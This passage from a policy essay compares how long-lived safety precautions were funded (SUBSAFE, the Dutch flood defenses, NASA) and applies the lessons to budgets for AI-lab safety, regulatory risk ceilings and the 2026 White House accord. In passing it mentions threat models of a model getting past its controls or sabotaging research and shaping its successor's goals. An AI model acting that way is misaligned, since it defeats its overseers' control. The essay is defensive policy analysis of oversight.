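| California's mobile hospitals | Yearly state budget | Governor and legislature, in any budget | None that prevented the cut | None | None, only a forecast |
| Finland's reserve | Energy levy in a separate fund | Parliament, by leaving the levy unchanged | For reserves in general, but not directly for protective equipment | None for the medical stock | None recent, but memories of war |
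| Shuttle safety at NASA | The shuttle program's own budget | Shuttle managers, by granting waivers | Internal rules, often waived | Every flight | Challenger, 1986 |
| SUBSAFE | Part of the cost of each submarine | Navy leaders, with approval from technical and compliance staff | Internal rules, rarely waived | Every certification and audit | Thresher, 1963 |
| New Orleans levees | Yearly votes in Congress, plus a local share | President and Congress, in any budget | Approved by law, with no deadline | Storms | Betsy, 1965 |
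| Dutch flood defenses | Statutory fund and water board taxes | Parliament, mainly by changing the law or the fund | Flood standards in law | Storms and regular assessments | North Sea flood, 1953 |

No single feature separates the three programs that lasted from the three that decayed. SUBSAFE has lasted under Navy rules, without a statute or its own fund. Finland's medical stock lasted through decades without use, while NASA's safety system decayed even though NASA used it on every flight. A past disaster doesn't guarantee that a program will last either, since Challenger and Hurricane Betsy prompted two of the programs that decayed.

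The closest thing to a common feature is in the column on who could weaken the program. In California, Washington and the shuttle program, people under pressure to save money or time could get the precaution itself relaxed quickly and without much notice. By contrast, a submarine builder who wants to skip a test has to persuade someone who gains nothing from the time saved, and a Dutch minister who wants to lower a dike standard has to publicly ask parliament to accept a higher chance of drowning for people in particular towns.

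Legal duties also seem to have helped most when they specified a result. Congress authorized a set of structures for New Orleans, so an agency could comply for 40 years without finishing them. Dutch law specifies how safe each place should be, so a weak dike counts as a failure even if every contractor did what the plan required. In Finland, hospitals were supposed to buy the medical equipment and a fund could have bought it, but neither did.

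Organizations remembered the lessons of accidents when they made them part of their routine. The Navy teaches people born after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 about its loss, and it demands records because of what investigators couldn't find out about the boat's joints. NASA fixed the rubber seals that had failed on Challenger, but it was less good at remembering how its managers had talked themselves into accepting damaged seals. Managers later accepted foam strikes in much the same way before the loss of Columbia.

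### What a fair sample would look like

All six cases were chosen because of how they turned out. Katrina and Columbia led to large inquiries that looked for neglect and found it. Investigators would probably also find tight budgets, old waivers and unfinished work at agencies that hadn't had an accident. The Columbia board had a similar problem when it compared NASA with successful organizations, since it couldn't tell how many organizations with the same habits had failed.

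Suppose 100 governments take similar precautions against a danger that has a 2% chance of striking each of them in any year. Half then drop the precautions and half keep them. After ten years, the danger will have struck about nine governments in each group. Historians will write about the nine disasters and perhaps the nine successes. Nobody will study the 41 governments that dropped the precautions, saved the money and were not struck, so every cut in the history books will end badly.

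In the early 1960s, the US government marked thousands of public fallout shelters and stocked them with food and water. It later stopped replacing the supplies and let local officials throw them away. No nuclear attack came, so there was no inquiry into the decision, and it never appears in lists of precautions that governments foolishly abandoned. It may still have been a bad gamble that happened to turn out well.

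Good results after a reform are just as easy to over-interpret. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 shuttle flights, then flew 22 more after the Columbia accident without losing anyone. At the earlier loss rate, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about 67%, so the record is very weak evidence of whether the reforms worked. The Navy's record is much stronger evidence because it covers more than 60 years.

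Some precautions also last although they may do little good. Between 2006 and 2013, the British government spent £424 million on a stockpile of Tamiflu, an antiviral drug for influenza. In 2014, a review by the Cochrane research network found that the drug shortened symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of the hospital. Other researchers disputed some of these findings. Schwarzenegger's 2006 proposal also included $53 million for antiviral drugs, and California would have kept replacing them if it had never cut anything. A fund that politicians can't easily raid will protect mistaken purchases as well as sound ones. Finland's auditors, for example, have questioned whether a radio network for public authorities belongs in the country's fund.

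A better test would list precautions when governments adopted them, before anyone knew the outcome, and follow them all. The flood insurance records come close to doing this for households. Nobody seems to have done it for government programs with different kinds of funding. It is therefore plausible that dedicated money and independent checks make precautions last, but the evidence is a handful of chosen examples. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that yearly budgets make cuts easy. Budget records from California and New Orleans show that funding fell, however one judges the results.

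### If there is no second attempt

SUBSAFE, the Dutch defenses and New Orleans's current flood defenses all began after the kind of failure they were meant to prevent. After Katrina, Congress paid about $14.5 billion for the New Orleans system, many times the cost of finishing the old one, and it held when Hurricane Ida struck in 2021. Of the six programs, only California's hospitals were created because of a forecast, with no disaster of that kind in living memory, and they were fully funded for only five years.

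This pattern is discouraging because countries that depend on a first catastrophe to make them careful have no plan for one they can't recover from. The Navy still had a fleet after it lost Thresher, and the Dutch could drain their land and build higher dikes, but a worse disaster might leave nobody able to learn from it.

There are partial exceptions. The Dutch commission whose work led to the 2012 law was looking ahead to rising seas, not responding to a new flood at home, though it had recently seen New Orleans flood. But it could build on water boards, taxes and public habits that the country already had. Finland kept its medical stock for decades without needing it, though it could pay for the stock from a levy outside the ordinary budget.

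A near miss might also motivate precautions the way a disaster does. In October 2002, foam hit a space shuttle booster without doing serious harm, and NASA managers took this as evidence that the next launch could go ahead. The same managers had to meet a construction schedule for the International Space Station and decide how serious the strike had been, a decision the Navy would have given to someone else.

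## How can a lab or a government fund a precaution so that it lasts?

The Navy protected SUBSAFE by giving safety decisions to people who gained nothing from saving time or money. How a lab or government pays for a precaution can also protect it, although every funding method has a weakness.

### Six ways to protect the money

| Method | What it resists | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A share of the lab's current compute | Growth that would shrink a fixed promise | The lab relabels other work as safety, or the team gets more than it can use |
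| A prepaid fund held by a trustee (escrow) | A bad quarter or a new chief executive | The fund runs out, or can't buy chips in a shortage |
| A levy | Yearly budget fights | Legislators leave the rate unchanged while costs rise |
| A legal duty | New leaders, and rivals that cut corners | The law covers too little, or the penalty is too small |
| An outside auditor | Relabeling and quiet neglect | The auditor can report a problem but can't make anyone fix it |
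| A published reason and a waiting period before any cut | Sudden cuts | The lab lets the precaution wither by leaving jobs empty |

If a lab reserves a fixed share of its compute for safety, that compute can grow faster than the team that uses it. If the lab's compute doubles every year but its safety team doubles only every two years, each safety researcher has four times as much compute after four years. A prepaid fund tends to fall short as costs rise. If the work costs $100 million a year, a $500 million fund lasts five years, but it lasts barely three if the cost rises by 50% a year. Money is a poor substitute for chips when every chip is in use, so a fund meant for compute should hold contracts for capacity as well as cash.

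A levy could be very small. A 0.4% levy on compute spending would raise about $89 million a year from Anthropic alone, at the company's rate of spending in the second quarter of 2026. That is slightly more than the minimum that Fist and colleagues recommend for the US government's AI testing center. A levy on sales would be less reliable, because it would raise less if a danger took products off the market, which is when the testers would be busiest.

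What a legal duty requires depends on its wording. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety frameworks that also cover models used only inside the company. But Fist and colleagues point out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. Under the California law, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is as much as Anthropic was spending on compute every 24 minutes.

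SB 53 also contains a weak version of the rule on cuts. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, so the public may learn of a cut only after it has happened. A waiting period would give staff and outsiders time to object before a cut, but it would waste money when the cut was right. For example, six months' notice for a team that costs $100 million a year would waste $50 million if the lab no longer needed the team.

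### A budget for an invented lab

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on compute. It combines several of these methods in a safety budget with three parts.

| Part | What it provides | Yearly cost in quiet times | Extra yearly cost in an emergency | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent base | 4% of compute for monitoring and safety research, plus a standing red team | $500 million | None | A share of current compute, with six months' notice of any cut |
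| Reserve | The right to take back another 10% of compute at a week's notice | $200 million | $800 million | Contracts with customers |
| Restart plan | Records, test systems, a yearly drill and retainers for people who can join quickly | $30 million | $100 million | A prepaid fund |

The base is roughly the share of compute that Anthropic seems to spend on safety now. When the lab doesn't need the reserve's chips, they serve customers who get a 20% discount for accepting that they can lose access at a week's notice. The chips would earn $1 billion a year at full price, so the lab gives up $200 million a year to keep them available, and a further $800 million a year for as long as it uses them.

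The lab releases the reserve if its tests can't rule out a dangerous capability or if a model gets past its controls. The release ends after three months unless the head of safety or an outside auditor extends it. A finished restart plan reduces the time the lab needs to assemble a full emergency team from nine months to two, but the plan takes two years to prepare.

The table compares this budget with two simpler ones over ten years. One funds the whole emergency effort all the time, at $1.6 billion a year. The other funds only the base, so any response to an alarm has to be improvised.

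| What happens | Three-part budget | Everything at full strength | Base only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early danger: starts after one year and lasts 12 months | $8.2 billion; 5 months without the full team | $16 billion; no gap | $5.3 billion; 9 months without the full team |
| Late danger: starts after eight years and lasts 12 months | $8.2 billion; 2 months without the full team | $16 billion; no gap | $5.3 billion; 9 months without the full team |
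| False alarm: starts after three years and lasts 3 months | $7.5 billion | $16 billion | $5.0 billion |

If the danger comes early, the restart plan is only half finished when it arrives, so I assume the team takes five months to assemble. The chips are available within a week, and the base team can use some of them for wider monitoring, but it has too few people to use the rest. The restart plan costs the least of the three parts and takes the longest to build, so a lab that fears an early danger should prepare it before expanding anything else.

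If the danger comes late, the lab spends $5.84 billion before anything happens, and the budget has to get through eight yearly reviews. If each review has a 10% chance of ending the reserve and the restart plan, there is a 43% chance that both still exist when the lab needs them, and the average gap is about six months. If the notice rule lowers the chance of a cut to 2% per review, that 43% rises to 85% and the average gap falls to about three months. The 2% is a guess, but the example shows that making cuts harder can shorten the gap as much as a much better emergency plan would.

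The false alarm costs $225 million directly. It may cost more later, because customers who have lost their chips once could demand a larger discount. If the discount rose from 20% to 30%, the lab would lose another $675 million over the rest of the decade.

Running everything at full strength would close the two-month gap in the late case but cost $7.8 billion more. The extra spending is worthwhile if the gap adds at least a 0.78% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. For a lab that could lose only $100 billion, the added chance would have to be at least 7.8%, so the lab would probably accept a gap that the public would pay to close.

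These cases all leave out a danger that sets off no trigger. If that happened, the reserve would keep serving customers while the harm spread, and only the base would offer any protection. The lab should therefore spend much of the base on detection and let the head of safety release the reserve without a trigger. A mistaken release costs about $75 million a month.

### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

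The hypothetical lab controls its spending but not the risk that remains. A regulator may want to promise a result instead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan studies a regulator that promises to keep the risk in every month below a ceiling and to delay each new level of capability by no more than 12 months. The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if US development stopped.

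The ceiling in his 18-month scenario is a hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 0.016 for each company. Without new safety research, running the final model would by itself carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so the research has to halve the hazard almost six times.

If the lab used all its compute for safety and the research was as productive as the baseline assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction 17.2 months. Development can last up to 30 months, which is the 18 it would take at full speed plus the 12 of permitted delay, so the lab has enough time in principle.

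If safety research is only a fraction a as productive as the baseline, the reduction takes at least 17.2 / a months. The regulator can keep both of its promises only if this is no more than 30 months, so a must be at least 0.57. At half the baseline productivity, the reduction takes at least 34 months, and the regulator has to break one of the promises. A better schedule can't shorten these minimum times, because the calculation already gives safety research every chip for the entire period.

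In practice the lab needs more than 0.57, since it also has to build the final model. Gan describes a plan in which the lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then starts its normal 18 months of development a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, leaving the rest for safety research.

| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out, relative to the baseline | Can it promise both limits? | Value customers lose over five years |
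|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No, under any rule | Not applicable |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | Unknown |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1.00 | Yes | 4.1% |

At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed baseline, but customers get no service for the first 30 months. If the regulator can rule out anything below the baseline productivity, a plan that starts with only 7.5 months of pure safety research also leaves a risk of about 8%. Customers then lose about half of the first two years' value instead of all of it.

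The ceiling alone does not guarantee a risk as low as 8%. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. The plan does better because the hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. To guarantee a low total risk, a regulator would have to limit the total as well as the monthly rate.

The baseline productivity is a guess, as in Gan's work on compute. He also assumes that research on early models fully protects later ones. If half of that protection disappears as models improve, research must be more productive than the baseline for this plan to work. With better evidence on these two points, a regulator would know what it could honestly promise, and might be able to keep that promise at a much lower cost.

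### The AI Futures Project's pause, lag and risk limit

Besides requiring labs to devote minimum shares of compute to safety and to customers, the AI Futures Project proposes three ways for the US government to slow development. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making labs use all their compute to serve outside customers, which the project thinks would need almost no preparation. Labs could still prepare for the end of the pause by stockpiling training data beforehand and finding more efficient ways to run their models. The project therefore treats the pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

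How much safety research a pause produces depends heavily on how the lab uses its chips. In Gan's model, safety research moves at half its usual speed if all the compute goes to customers, but at 2.16 times its usual speed if the compute from capability research goes to safety instead. Each month of the pause therefore produces more than four times as much safety knowledge under the second arrangement, but auditors would have to check that the lab really was using those chips for safety.

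The second proposal would let labs use AI in their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. This lag would delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. It would also let the public use new models before labs used them to speed up research. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research have little reason to object, because the lag would hinder labs little if progress is slow. However, auditors would have to look at what models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

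Under the third proposal, independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap that risk at perhaps 1% a month. The project thinks this could be the best system, because a lab could move faster by proving that its methods were safer. But three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk for 18 months would together have a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe. The project calls the limit "enormously high" and contrasts it with aviation, where US regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. Assessors may be unable to enforce even the 1% limit, since METR's existing risk report doesn't give the kind of numerical estimates the system would need.

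Gan compared similar rules in ten versions of his model, after adjusting each rule to cause about a year's delay.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A pause that moves research compute to safety | A fall of 21 to 68 |
| A lag on models used for research | From a rise of 12 to a fall of 36 |
| A monthly risk ceiling | From a rise of 24 to a fall of 74 |

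A rule can raise the risk if it makes a lab run dangerous models for longer without learning much. The ceiling could lead to either the best result or the worst, so it is a poor first choice for a government that doesn't know how well safety research works. The pause is more dependable, as long as it comes early and the chips go to safety research.

The project recommends testing all its proposals now, including a minimum safety share of 5% to 20%. Trials would show auditors what access they need before anyone relies on them. The trials would also set a precedent, which could make a stricter rule easier to introduce later.

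### Measures worth having even if the danger is small

Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, are more wary of slowing AI. They propose 23 measures that should be worth adopting even if automated AI research turns out to be harmless. They also say a measure should target serious and irreversible harm, and should not slow the spread of existing AI, put careful labs and countries at a disadvantage, or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

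The recommendation with the clearest price is to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. That would pay for 184 staff at about $457,000 each, including equipment and other costs. The center would place some of them inside the labs and have a direct line to a senior official. Fist and colleagues consider the center's independence more important than its size.

They also want the center to sign contracts with labs, for example to subsidize compute for alignment teams. That could protect safety research from cuts in a lab's quarterly budget, but $84 million would have covered Anthropic's compute for less than a day and a half in the second quarter of 2026. The center would do more good by spending the money on people who can test models and check what labs do with their own chips.

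The proposal passes its own test fairly easily, since a government that uses AI widely needs people who understand it. The funding is less certain to last. If Congress voted on it every year, it would be as easy to cut as the funding for California's mobile hospitals. A levy on the labs would protect it better, though they might then expect more influence over the office they were funding.

### The White House accord's deadlines

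The six companies that signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026, agreed to four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, give an internal team the power to check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results. The text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), requires the internal team to make sure that problems are fixed as well as found.

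The accord originally had no dates, but the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some on December 3, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By December 31, each company must form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review whether it is complying.

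These dates make it easier to see whether a company has done anything, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and they could start a month before the company has any standards for them to check. The pledges are also voluntary, so a company that met every deadline in January could still cut its internal team's budget in February.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomes the accord as a step toward self-regulation, although he thinks it leaves important questions unanswered. The accord's main value for funding may be that someone would notice a cut. A board committee that receives regular reports will find it harder to claim it didn't know a team had shrunk. That protection would be stronger if the auditors could publish their findings and the companies had to explain any cut in advance.

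For now, the state laws are the only measures discussed here that legally bind the labs. They cover what a lab publishes, reports and does under its own framework, which the lab can change. The AI Futures Project's rules and the $84 million budget are proposals, and the federal transparency bills that Fist and colleagues discuss had not become law when they wrote. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and regularly send the government confidential assessments of the risks from models they use internally. This reporting would give officials better information about a weakened precaution, but it wouldn't fund a replacement.

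### The case against binding too firmly

A firm commitment can also make a mistake hard to correct, such as a badly chosen trigger. If a law released a lab's reserve only when a model passed a particular hacking test, the lab might keep selling the chips while a model became dangerous in some other way. A trigger that is too sensitive may go off when there is no danger, and the lab may start to ignore it.

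A long-term fund can end up paying for outdated work. For example, a ten-year fund restricted to monitoring models' written reasoning would keep paying for it after researchers had found something better. The people whose jobs depended on the fund would also have a reason to defend it.

A strong regulator could abuse its power. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, and that companies would pressure the assessors for good results. The concern is relevant now because President Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with him. Greg Brockman,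 who signed the voluntary safety pact for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million. The donations don't prove that anyone got favorable treatment, but they are a good reason to limit such a board's discretion.

### Rules that can change without being easy to drop

Most of these objections are about the details of a commitment, and a lab or legislature can deal with many of them by fixing the purpose and leaving the method open. A fund's rules could require it to spend its money on safety research but let it move the money from one method to another. The Dutch flood standards work similarly.

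Regular reviews help to correct bad triggers and outdated spending, but a review can end without a decision. Suppose a legislature has a 20% chance of deadlock at each review of a rule. If the rule expires without a new vote, it has only a 33% chance of surviving five reviews, even if most members want to keep it. A permanent base should therefore continue unless somebody makes the case for a cut. Emergency measures should have an end date, because a pause or a released reserve costs far more each month than the base. In the invented budget, a false alarm that ran for a year because nobody reviewed it would cost $900 million instead of $225 million.

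The AI Futures Project would let the government loosen its risk limit if China sped up and tighten it if China adopted similar rules. Loosening the limit is sensible if a rival really is about to take the lead, but an adjustable limit has the same weakness as the exceptions for competition in the labs' own policies. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring published evidence about the rival and making any relaxation expire after a few months.

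The rules hardest for governments to abuse tend to be crude. A compute share applies to every company equally, and an auditor can check it by counting chips, but it takes little account of how dangerous a particular model is. A risk limit takes more account of that danger but depends on the judgment of a few assessors. This is a good argument for the project's suggestion to start with simple rules and rely more on judgment once the assessors have had practice.

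A commitment can also be easier to accept if people agree early on the threshold that triggers it. Fist and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about the danger could still agree on what should happen if AI research passed a specified level of automation. Someone who doubts that it will reach that level gives up little by agreeing, while someone who is worried gets a promise of action. Agreement is easiest while both still believe their own forecasts, so waiting for clearer evidence could make it harder.

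Reviews also have to be timed to advances in the models. Most of the danger in Gan's scenario falls within three months, so one yearly review could come just before those months and the next long after them. A rule for that period would need to require a review at each large gain in capability, whatever the date, and the base and the reserve would need to be in place already.
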